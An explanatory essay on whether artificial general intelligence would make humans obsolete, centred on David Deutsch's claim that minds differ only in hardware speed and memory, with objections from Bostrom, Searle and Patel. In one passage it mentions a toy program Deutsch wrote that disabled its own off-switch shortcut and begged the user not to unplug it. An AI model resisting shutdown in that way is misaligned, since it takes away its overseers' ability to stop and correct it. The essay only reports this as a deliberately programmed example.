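# Would artificial general intelligence make humans obsolete? The dispute over whether machine minds differ from ours only in hardware and speed

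## What would it mean for humans to be obsolete?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. If someone builds one, it may do many people's jobs better than they can, and people have long disagreed about what would follow. Medicine offers an early example. The American Medical Association, a professional body of US doctors, has objected to a paper that found AI outperforming human doctors, as Landymore (2026) reported in *American Medical Association Fires Back*. One camp, led by the physicist David Deutsch, holds that even a machine that diagnoses better than a doctor has no thought the doctor could not also have. On this view, the machine has only read more, works faster, and can run in a thousand hospitals at once. The other camp replies that machines could come to think in ways no doctor ever could, or that enough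 speed and memory would leave the doctor with nothing to do even if they didn't.

### AGI and superintelligence

Even AGI has no settled definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists several competing ones, including that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who defines it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the tests psychologists give to people, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight them equally. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with no points for storing new long-term memories. A machine must match the adult on all ten abilities, so one with a single deep gap fails however well it does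 elsewhere, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A machine could therefore put many people out of work without counting as AGI by their definition. Deutsch defines AGI more narrowly still, as a machine that creates explanations and chooses its own problems.

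Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. "Nearly every field" rules out systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people do but does nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the term. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) already argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. The definition leaves open whether the machine would be conscious, as Bostrom says explicitly in a later work quoted in *AI as IA* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets AGI at roughly the level of the median person and superintelligence far higher. It defines a superintelligence as one that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so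 in perhaps a tenth of the time.

By late 2026 AI systems were much better than most people at some kinds of work but not at others. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Another run produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. AI does less well at professional work with drawings and spreadsheets. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis built 200 tasks modelled on real jobs in 83 occupations. Each task would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. In one task, the AI has to check whether the doors and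 windows agree across a building's floor plans, sections and elevations. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder criteria on a weighted average, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). This doesn't mean that it finished 56.6% of the jobs without a mistake. According to Jawa Pos' *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that AI was now generally smarter than the best scientists, which it had not been at the start of the year, but that human judgement and accountability were still necessary.

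### Obsolete in what?

There is no contradiction in Altman's two remarks, because a person can lose one use and keep another.

People would be obsolete in work if no task remained that was worth hiring a person to do at a living wage. The usual comparison is with horses, whose numbers fell even though they could pull as well as before. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, according to a review of Bostrom's book on the website Fourmilab.

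People would be obsolete in judgement if adding a person's opinion to the machine's never improved a decision. Genewein and colleagues consider something close to this as an alternative definition of superintelligence, in which the machine alone performs about as well as the machine together with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people are no longer needed. They argue that even if people could add no thinking of their own, the machine would still need them to produce results that people find worthwhile. This argument is about whose wants the machine serves, and it would apply equally to a doctor treating a patient who knows no medicine.

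People would be obsolete in understanding if they could not follow, even with help, what the machines had found out.

Any of these can happen without the others. An insurer might replace its claims staff with software that makes more mistakes but costs a hundredth as much. The staff would still understand the decisions and could improve them, but nobody would pay them to. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, raises the same possibility for the whole economy, where machines might replace almost everyone because they are so much cheaper, though they often do a poorer job. In a hospital, a machine might make every clinical decision better alone than with a doctor's advice. The doctors could still follow its reasons once it had set them out, and the hospital would still pay nurses to lift patients and sit with them. Or a machine might design a drug through chemistry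 that no chemist can follow. Chemists would still have trials to run, and patients would still have views about which side effects they can live with, which ought to affect who gets the drug.

Some writers use "obsolete" to mean something worse. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) is mainly about human extinction caused by a machine that is indifferent to people rather than hostile. That risk is separate from job loss, because a machine could be dangerous long before it had put everyone out of work.

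### Degree and kind

Two minds differ in degree when one does what the other does, but faster, with more memory or in more copies. They differ in kind when one can have thoughts that the other could never have, however much time and help it got. A person who needs a week for a sum that a laptop finishes in a second differs from the laptop in degree, at least in arithmetic. A dog seems to differ from a person in kind, since another year would not help it understand the theory of prime numbers.

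Most of the dispute is about the words "however much time and help". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, makes the same distinction. It contrasts a system that has better resources with one that does things people could not do "even given unlimited time", and it compares the better-equipped system to a crane, which lifts more than a person can but is still lifting. But nobody can observe what people would do with unlimited time. If a team of mathematicians still can't follow a machine's argument after ten years, they may lack the concepts, or they may need more time.

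A difference of degree can be large. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's but was otherwise the same would differ only in degree.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, and they fit the line between degree and kind only roughly.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", according to a definition quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). Bostrom's simplest case is an emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a human brain. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, repeats his examples of what an emulation could do if it ran ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain. It could finish a book within seconds, and a doctoral thesis would take it one afternoon. The arithmetic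 is about right, since four hours at that speed are equivalent to 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million times the speed, an eight-hour working day would be equivalent to about 900 years.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current thinking system. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on problems that split into parts which members can solve in parallel and check separately. Adding members helps less with other problems. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to this chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

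A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a certain mental capability and people who lack it. Such a mind could carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, though it might be no quicker at the tasks they can do. This is the form of superintelligence that sounds like a difference in kind, but someone can accept that people cannot do these tasks in practice and still hold that they could with enough time and help.

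Bostrom then distinguishes a mind's direct reach, what it can do now, from its indirect reach, what it could do after building better minds. The three forms differ in direct reach, since each suits different tasks. Bostrom thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each form could lead to the others. A speed superintelligence could spend subjective centuries designing a quality superintelligence, then give it the problem. A quality superintelligence could design faster hardware for itself or run many copies of itself.

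If Bostrom is right, a mind that beats ours only in speed could eventually get any problem solved that a qualitatively smarter mind could solve, which narrows the gap between the camps. They still disagree about whether the fast mind would understand the solution or only own a machine that did. It is also unclear how far the point extends to ordinary people, who are slow but can build things too. Genewein and colleagues face this problem when they define superintelligence by comparison with human performance, because people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and letting it do the task. They consider this against the spirit of the term, so they give the imaginary experts in their comparison only ten years and the technology of 2010.

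### Turing machines and universality

Deutsch's case draws on a much older idea, from the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a very simple imaginary device, which people now call a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol, and a head that looks at one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states, which are just labels for where it has got to in its routine. A table of rules does the rest. The current state and the symbol under the head together determine what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Here is a complete table, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*:

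| State | Square under the head | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | 0 | right | B |
| B | blank | 1 | right | A |

The machine starts in state A on an empty tape. It prints 0, steps right and enters state B, where it prints 1, steps right and returns to A. It repeats this cycle forever, filling the tape with 010101 and so on.

A machine with a slightly longer table can do arithmetic. To add 3 and 4, a machine with four working states starts with 3 written as four 1s and 4 as five 1s, separated by a single 0. Each number gets one extra 1 so that zero has a mark of its own. The machine replaces the 0 with a 1, which makes ten 1s in a row, and then erases two from the left-hand end. The remaining eight 1s stand for 7.

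Turing then used the fact that a rule table is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. One part of the universal machine's tape holds the rules of another machine, and another part holds a running record of that machine's tape, state and head position. The universal machine reads the latest entry in the record, finds the rule that applies, writes the next entry, and repeats. Given the right rules, it can do, step by step, whatever any other Turing machine does. This ability to run any program, given enough time and memory, is called computational universality. A laptop has it too, except that its memory is limited.

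Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable. If they are right, no future computer will compute something that a universal machine could not. Some problems can't be solved by any of these machines. For example, Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. A universal machine also needs enough time and memory, and some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

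A person with a pencil and enough paper and patience can also follow a rule table, and so is universal in the same sense. But following a rule table may not be the same as understanding what it computes.

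## Why might hardware be the only difference between minds?

Deutsch thinks that people can do more than follow a rule table. They can also come to understand what it computes, and he believes that this ability is universal too. He has argued for this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in an essay and in many interviews, though he seldom sets out every step in one place. Put together, the argument goes like this:

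1. Thinking is a kind of computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
3. People are universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all.
4. Minds reach this universality in a single jump, and nothing lies above it.
5. Technology can raise a person's speed and memory to the level of any machine's. This is the upgrade premise.

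Deutsch concludes that an AGI, in his narrow sense of the term, would have the same range of thought as a human. It would be a person and could be as dangerous as people can be, but it would not supersede us.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch responds briefly to the worry that AGIs might be to us as we are to insects. He argues that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. The passage doesn't mention universal explainers, and without them it shows only that a brain could run an AGI's program. Deutsch gave a fuller answer in *David Deutsch*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. That answer had two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

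### The hardware half

Deutsch treats thought as computation because he holds that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, and a brain is a physical object. The Church–Turing thesis was a conjecture when Turing proposed it, but Deutsch told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, that he had since proved it on the assumption that quantum theory is true.

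The claim that a simulated brain would think depends on the further assumption that thinking consists in the computation, whatever hardware carries it out. Deutsch admits that nobody can prove a simulated person is possible without building one, or at least having a design that provably works. But he told Patel that anyone who calls it impossible should explain what would prevent it.

Deutsch argued in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast episode, that the brain is universal. Since a person can follow any rule table, the brain has at least the power of a universal Turing machine, and no known model of computation has more. The brain could therefore compute exactly the same things as a laptop, a chess engine or a large language model. Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, asked whether the brain might be a quantum computer, and Deutsch said he doubted it. Either way, the brain could compute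 the same things, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though sometimes much more slowly.

A computer that could solve a problem might still take too long to do it. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 million trillion trillion round trips. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Better methods solve a 30-city problem almost at once on the same machine, and that gain comes entirely from software. In Deutsch's view, minds can differ only in the speed and memory of their hardware and in the programs they run.

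Some people object that the brain has a special region for love or for mathematical insight, which a machine would lack. If it does, that region affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and changes in chemical concentrations. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could replace the region, and the rest of the brain would work as before. Deutsch says that a person born without the region would be able to feel love once fitted with the device. This assumes that love consists in what the region does to the rest of the brain. Someone who thinks love depends on the living tissue itself will disagree, but they also don't accept the premise that thinking is computation.

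Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind. Someone would have to make intricate changes to its neurons, and the ape would have much less memory and none of our specialised regions, but he doubts that people use all of those regions at once. He calls the project highly immoral, since it would put a person into deficient hardware. He told Carroll that we differ from the great apes by "a few K of code", about as much information as a page or two of text.

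### Conjecture and criticism

The software half of the argument is about that small piece of code. Any laptop is computationally universal, but no laptop understands quantum mechanics, so the claim that people are universal explainers must be about the program that human brains run. Deutsch concedes that this claim is "very controversial" but thinks the case for it is just as compelling.

His account of the program comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper thought people arrive at theories by guessing, not by deriving them from observations. They notice a problem, guess at an explanation, and then look for errors in it by argument and, in science, by experiment. A guess that survives is still only the best one so far.

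Deutsch used the question of why the stars don't fall down to show Naval that guessing is easy. He said he could produce sixty answers an hour, such as that angels hold the stars up or that the stars are holes in the firmament. These answers are bad because they are easy to vary. Giants would work as well as angels, and the angels don't explain why the planets wander across the sky while the other stars keep their pattern. A good explanation is hard to vary, because changing a part of it spoils its account of the things it explains. A theory can be testable and still be bad. Deutsch gave the example of taking constructor theory, his own unfinished approach to physics, and adding a prediction that the stock market will rise wildly next year. The result would be testable, but it wouldn't explain anything.

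Deutsch says people use the same method when they learn from each other. In his 2019 essay, he describes an early human who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. The learner can see the movements but has to guess their purpose. Most guesses will be wrong, so the learner also needs a way to correct them. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, the standard method of adjusting confidence in a hypothesis as evidence comes in, could not do this alone because it can only choose among guesses the learner already has. He thinks children learn to speak the same way, and he told Sana that this is why everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language.

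If no procedure leads from data to explanations, then a thinking machine or an alien has to guess, just as humans do. Since there are more ways to be wrong than right, it also has to criticise its guesses. Neither requirement depends on neurons, so Deutsch infers that all thinkers, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge in fundamentally the same way, and he calls all of them people.

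I think it's fair to grant him the shared method, if Popper is right.

But two thinkers could both guess and criticise, and still differ in which guesses ever occur to them. To rule that out, Deutsch must also claim that a mind with this method has no limit on what it can explain, and that no better method exists.

### The jump to universality

*The Beginning of Infinity* describes several inventions in which a modest change took a system from covering some of its domain to covering all of it, often when the inventors had a smaller aim. Deutsch calls this the jump to universality. The largest common Roman numeral was M, for a thousand, so writing a million that way would take a thousand Ms. The Indian system, which most of the world now uses, can express any whole number with ten symbols because each symbol's value depends on its place. Picture writing needs a new sign for each new word,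 while an alphabet can spell words that nobody has coined yet. Deutsch thinks that our ancestors' minds also made a jump to universality.

To show what changed, Deutsch compares thinking with biological evolution, which also creates a kind of knowledge by variation and selection. Evolution can reach a design only through steps that each leave a viable organism. The bombardier beetle, for example, squirts boiling liquid at its enemies. Deutsch told Naval that its ancestors could have developed this ability gradually, because squirting cold water is already somewhat useful and squirting warmer water is slightly more so. A half-made campfire is useless, and no species has evolved the ability to make campfires. A person, however, can think through any number of useless intermediate ideas on the way to a good one. Deutsch therefore takes campfires as a sign that *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals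 were already universal explainers.

Deutsch thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, though poor memory might make it harder to use. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and leaps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it, and asked whether this was a limited form of creativity. Deutsch said it was a very sophisticated inherited program, probably the same one that lets the cat jump onto a branch.

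Patel also pointed out that over a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes. Brain damage aside, he attributes such differences to software, and compares them to a friend who can't speak Mandarin and would like to, but not enough to learn it. When Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, Deutsch suggested that adults might treat the twins alike because of some trait that nobody has identified. By Deutsch's own standard, this is a weak explanation because it is easy to vary.

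Deutsch also claims that nothing lies above universality. He can support this for computation with Turing's work and his own proof, but he has no such proof for explanation. Carroll asked whether he could define explanatory universality as rigorously as Turing completeness, the technical name for computational universality. Deutsch said that he couldn't and that nobody ever would, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation. He compared this with mathematics, where no fixed set of formal rules captures every truth.

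Deutsch argues from what he calls the principle of optimism, that anything the laws of physics don't forbid is achievable with enough knowledge. Suppose that physics permits a certain tower, but that people could never build it, whatever program they ran in their brains. Every attempt would fail, just as every attempt to exceed the speed of light fails. Scientists could test for this failure, and if it held up, they would have found a law of physics that forbids the tower, contradicting the assumption that physics permits it. Deutsch concludes that there is only one kind of explanatory universality, and that we have it.

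This argument is about what people can build, but people can build things they don't understand. A construction crew could put up the tower by following a machine's instructions without knowing why it stays up. Fourmilab's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* says that people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the necessary tools, which might include "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If building such tools counts as explaining, people could be universal explainers and still be surpassed by the machines that do the explaining. Deutsch clearly means something stronger, that people could understand the explanations themselves.

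### Physics that people could never grasp

The astronomer Martin Rees doubts this stronger claim. As Deutsch described the view to Patel, people can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't, so aliens may comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't. Extra brain hardware wouldn't help us, because the aliens' hardware suits those concepts and ours doesn't. The biologist John Haldane similarly suspected that the universe is "queerer than we can suppose", and Richard Dawkins agrees with him. Deutsch gives their reasoning in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that Eliason quotes. They argue that our senses can't detect neutrinos or quasars, and that we have no more reason to expect our brains to understand them. If we have understood them so far, it was by luck that will run out.

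Deutsch's first reply uses the hardware half of the argument. The aliens' special organ is a computer, whatever it does, so people could build a device that does the same and connect it to their brains. He told Sana that if the new physics is too complicated for a small brain, pencil and paper or a computer will solve the problem.

His other reply is to the idea that some concepts would stay out of reach regardless. He compares this to believing that the top of Mount Olympus is inaccessible because supernatural people live there. He does accept limits that someone can explain. For example, mathematicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, meaning they can be neither proved nor disproved. But if the laws of physics turned out to contain an undecidable function, he says, physicists could still write it down and study its properties, even though they couldn't calculate its values.

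This reasonably puts the burden of proof on Rees, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, since an ape couldn't explain what it is missing either. As for the first reply, if a person needs an implant to grasp the aliens' physics, then people can't grasp it as they are now, so Deutsch's answer depends on the upgrade premise as well as on the universality of the brain.

### Why Deutsch thinks present AI is not AGI

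Deutsch expects AGI to come eventually, but he sees no sign that anyone knows how to build it. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, states his view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI.

Deutsch usually explains this with chess. He writes that since Turing's first design in 1948, every improvement in chess programs has come from confining the search more tightly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also play for the most interesting position, invent another game or refuse to play. He told Naval that he once wrote a program that disabled the shortcut for switching it off and begged the user not to pull the plug. He doesn't count that as disobedience, because he had programmed it to do so. He would begin to take a chess program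 seriously if it said, without being programmed to, that it preferred tennis.

Chess engines are a poor model of today's AI, since one language model can write essays, translate and prove theorems. Deutsch said in 2025 that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast. He likes them and hopes they will go further in what he calls a great direction, but he told Sana that it is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He added that much of what people do isn't creative either. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless because the goal is fixed in advance, whereas a gardener works out what the garden should be while gardening.

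Deutsch draws an economic conclusion from this. When Patel asked about an AI that made a trillion dollars by trading shares, Deutsch said that the valuable idea would belong to whoever designed the system. He also said that most value in the economy comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone. In his view, an AGI is the only kind of AI that could have that idea.

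In the Sana interview, Deutsch said that the sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it, rather than anything in the machine itself. He also accepted a different test that year. On 24 September 2025, Altman was on stage in Berlin when the host surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford, according to telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had decided to work on that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, as The Decoder reported in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said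 in the same exchange that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* (2025) objects that such a model might not master much else. That matters if AGI is defined by breadth, but Deutsch cares whether the machine found the problem and the explanation for itself. A more serious difficulty is that nobody could tell straight away whether GPT-8 had succeeded. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have sophisticated candidates, such as string theory, but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI could add another candidate, but physicists would still have to test it experimentally.

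AI has since come closer to part of Altman's test. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a paper, written with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a new mathematical approach to quantising gravity, though Inc. Russia says it is too early to call it a full quantum theory of gravity. Five days earlier the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers (Mint, *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, 2026).

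Deutsch's remarks about language models predate these results, but his criteria suggest how a defender could respond. The Riemann hypothesis was a fixed goal that a person had stated in 1859. The proof is correct, but no person yet knows why the theorem is true, according to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* (2026). Deutsch wants explanations, and a proof that doesn't show anyone why a theorem is true is at best half an explanation. But Inc. Russia describes a new way of working in which a model proposes hypotheses and looks for counterexamples while other software checks the logic. That sounds a lot like conjecture and criticism. If it is, the strongest remaining reason to deny that these systems are AGIs in Deutsch's sense is that people still choose the problems.

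### Which premises carry the conclusion?

If thinking is computation and brains are universal computers, a person with enough paper could run an AGI's program by hand. It doesn't follow from this alone that the person would understand the AGI's ideas, since a laptop with enough memory could also run the program, and nobody would say the laptop understood them. Deutsch's claim that AGIs would have the same range as us therefore depends on the two premises that no theorem supports, which are that people are universal explainers and that there is nothing above universal explainers.

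Even if the other premises are true, AGIs could still supersede us. A person working at one step a second would need about 32,000 years to follow a trillion steps of a machine's work. The two might have the same range, but nobody would wait for the person's answer. Only the upgrade premise addresses this difference in speed. Deutsch defends it by saying that "a human can have a fast computer", just as people have had writing and tallying for thousands of years. But owning a fast computer is different from thinking fast, and Patel told him he didn't accept that human brains could gain speed and memory so easily.

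## Does it follow that people could understand anything a machine can?

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described someone who runs a program without understanding anything it does. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese characters. The person looks up the characters in the rulebook, copies out the reply it gives, and passes that back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Yet the person inside "does not understand a word of Chinese" (*The Chinese Room Argument*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

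Searle was arguing about machines. He reasoned that if running the program doesn't make the person understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand Chinese either, because the computer has nothing the person lacks. He concluded that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. Deutsch rejects this because he believes thinking is computation. People on his side usually give the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the charge that Searle focuses on the wrong agent. According to this reply, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what any character meant.

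Philosophers still disagree about whether anything in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Searle thinks nothing does, and his critics think the system does, but neither side thinks the person running the program does. So even if an AGI understood some new physics, a person could run its whole program by hand without learning that physics.

Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I", which appears in a passage of *The Beginning of Infinity*. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of that passage, one commenter answers that the pencil helped Einstein because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. The commenter imagines a vast computer that simulates a human being down to the smallest physical detail. Its builder could prove that the simulation was exact and still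 not understand it in the ordinary sense.

Someone who worked through a modern computation by hand would take in very little of it, because at each step they would learn only which symbol to write next. A single AI chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations in a second. At one step a second, without sleep, a person would need about 32 million years to do the same. If they wrote thirty steps on each sheet, the stack of paper would be more than eight times as high as the distance to the Moon.

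### Understanding as compression

Deutsch can reply that people understand a long calculation by finding a short explanation of its result, not by following every step. Suppose a machine adds up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10<sup>15</sup>. That also takes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps, so a person would need 32 million years to copy it. But they could pair 1 with 10<sup>15</sup>, 2 with the number just below 10<sup>15</sup>, and so on. Each pair adds up to 10<sup>15</sup> + 1, and there are half of 10<sup>15</sup> pairs, so one multiplication gives the total. Someone who sees this knows why the total is what it is, which they couldn't have learned from doing the additions alone.

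Some AI researchers build on the same idea. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that solves abstract reasoning puzzles by searching for the rule that best compresses the examples. The program scored only 13.33% on a public set of these puzzles, but people can read every rule it finds.

People can also understand something without being able to calculate it. Another commenter in the online discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and produces a third. Its definition fits on three lines. For the inputs 4 and 2, its value has 19,729 digits, and for 5 and 5, nobody could write the value down even using every atom in the universe. The commenter says computing it with an infinite notebook would add little to their understanding. Mathematicians understand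 the function well because they know its definition and can prove things about it.

So the Chinese room refutes the inference from "people can run any program" to "people can understand anything", but it doesn't refute Deutsch. To reach his conclusion through compression, he has to show that every explanation a machine could have also has a version short enough for a person and made of ideas a person can learn.

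The theory of computing doesn't guarantee that people could understand anything a machine can. Most strings of 0s and 1s can't be compressed much. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits, because there are too few shorter strings to represent the rest. Deutsch could say that a string with no pattern has no explanation, so a machine couldn't understand it either. That seems right, but some things do have a pattern and still can't be compressed into anything short. Suppose a theory of some disease reduces a trillion measurements to ten million interacting rules, and nobody can reduce it further. A machine might hold all the rules in memory at once and work out what follows from changing one of them. A person who read a rule every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take about nine and a half years to read them all, and would have forgotten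 most of them by the end.

Deutsch in effect assumes that a theory like this always breaks down into parts that have short explanations. Engineers understand an airliner this way, though none of them could describe every component. The assumption has often held in science, but it is about what the world is like and doesn't follow from universality.

### Where does universality begin?

Two weeks before he interviewed Deutsch in January 2022, Patel published the essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*. He argued that the universal explainers hypothesis is wrong because it "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

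Deutsch attributes the animals' cleverness to inherited programs. He told Patel that a wolf's program can guide it through a pattern of trees it has never seen, but a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free. The dog has no program for briefly making matters worse to get out, though it might have had one if its ancestors had often needed it.

The differences between people are harder for him to explain. If a mind is either universal or not, there must be a point at which universality begins. On the forum LessWrong, the user DragonGod argued that a motivated and intelligent human with enough time and resources could grasp anything. A commenter asked whether this was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and finally asked for the exact IQ at which it becomes true. Anyone who names a threshold would have to explain why having ten points fewer rules universality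 out, when having ten points more only saves time. If there is no such point because the concept is fuzzy, then universality comes in degrees, and some possible mind might have more of it than the cleverest human.

One reply is to accept that the threshold for universality lies somewhere near the bottom of the human range. Another commenter points out that human mental abilities have hardly changed since before the first civilisations. This suggests that humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation. If doing so requires universality, it would not be surprising if the threshold were close to our level.

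Deutsch doesn't give this answer, because he thinks nearly everyone without brain damage is universal. He told Patel that too many Americans have very low literacy for the cause to be hardware. But many common conditions, such as short-sightedness, are physical.

Deutsch attributes differences in what people understand to culture. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of another civilisation's culture before they could learn quantum computing. He says this can be done, and mentions relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, goes further. According to the podcast episode *Episode 53*, Hall holds that everyone has an equal capacity to learn, and that people differ only in how interested they are in the knowledge that society happens to value.

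Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take lower-paid jobs, just as less able people would have to. Deutsch said this treated a choice as though hardware had forced it. He said that if most good jobs in a society required fluent Mandarin, Hall would end up in a menial job and people would wrongly blame his brain. But almost every child who grows up among Mandarin speakers learns Mandarin, whereas many children take ten years of mathematics lessons and learn little algebra. Lack of interest may explain part of that difference, but it would have to explain all of it for Hall to be right.

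#### The twin evidence

Patel's best evidence is still identical twins raised in different families. He put the correlation between their IQs at 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and said one person's scores on two different days are about as close. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Deutsch whether the heritability of traits like IQ constrains his theory. "It would if it was true," Deutsch said. He pointed out that where people live is also heritable, in the sense that it runs in families. Genes might also affect behaviour through a person's looks, if adults treat good-looking children differently, and identical twins look the same wherever they grow up.

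The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that researchers have four ways of measuring heritability. They compare identical twins with fraternal twins, study twins who grew up apart, compare adopted siblings with biological ones, and look for statistical links between traits and the genome. All four point to a substantial genetic influence on nearly every measurable psychological trait. Pinker agreed with Deutsch that none of this shows how genes exert that influence. A child who finds learning easy may spend more time in libraries and stay at school longer, so a small inherited advantage grows. Pinker suggested that this is one reason the heritability of intelligence tends to rise with age, as people get to choose their own surroundings.

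Deutsch's suggestion about looks is possible, but he offers no evidence for it. Researchers could test it by finding unrelated people who look alike and checking whether their IQs are similar. To produce a correlation of 0.8, the effect of looks would have to far outweigh the differences between the families. It's much more likely that some of the genes affect how well the brain learns. If so, Hall's claim that everyone has the same capacity to learn is probably false.

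Universality could be true even if IQ is heritable. IQ tests measure what people can solve in an hour or two, and two people with very different scores could still eventually understand the same things. Deutsch has always said that hardware can limit speed and memory. He also told Patel that software can be genetic, meaning it is there at birth but can still change. So he didn't need to tell Walker that heritability would be a problem for his view.

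This defence makes universality less useful. If inherited differences in speed and memory keep some people from mastering quantum computing in a lifetime, even though they could do it in a thousand years, a machine's far larger advantages could leave everyone in the same position. According to *Episode 54*, however, Patel admitted that his own alternative to universality, a "Hardware+Scaling" hypothesis, was also problematic.

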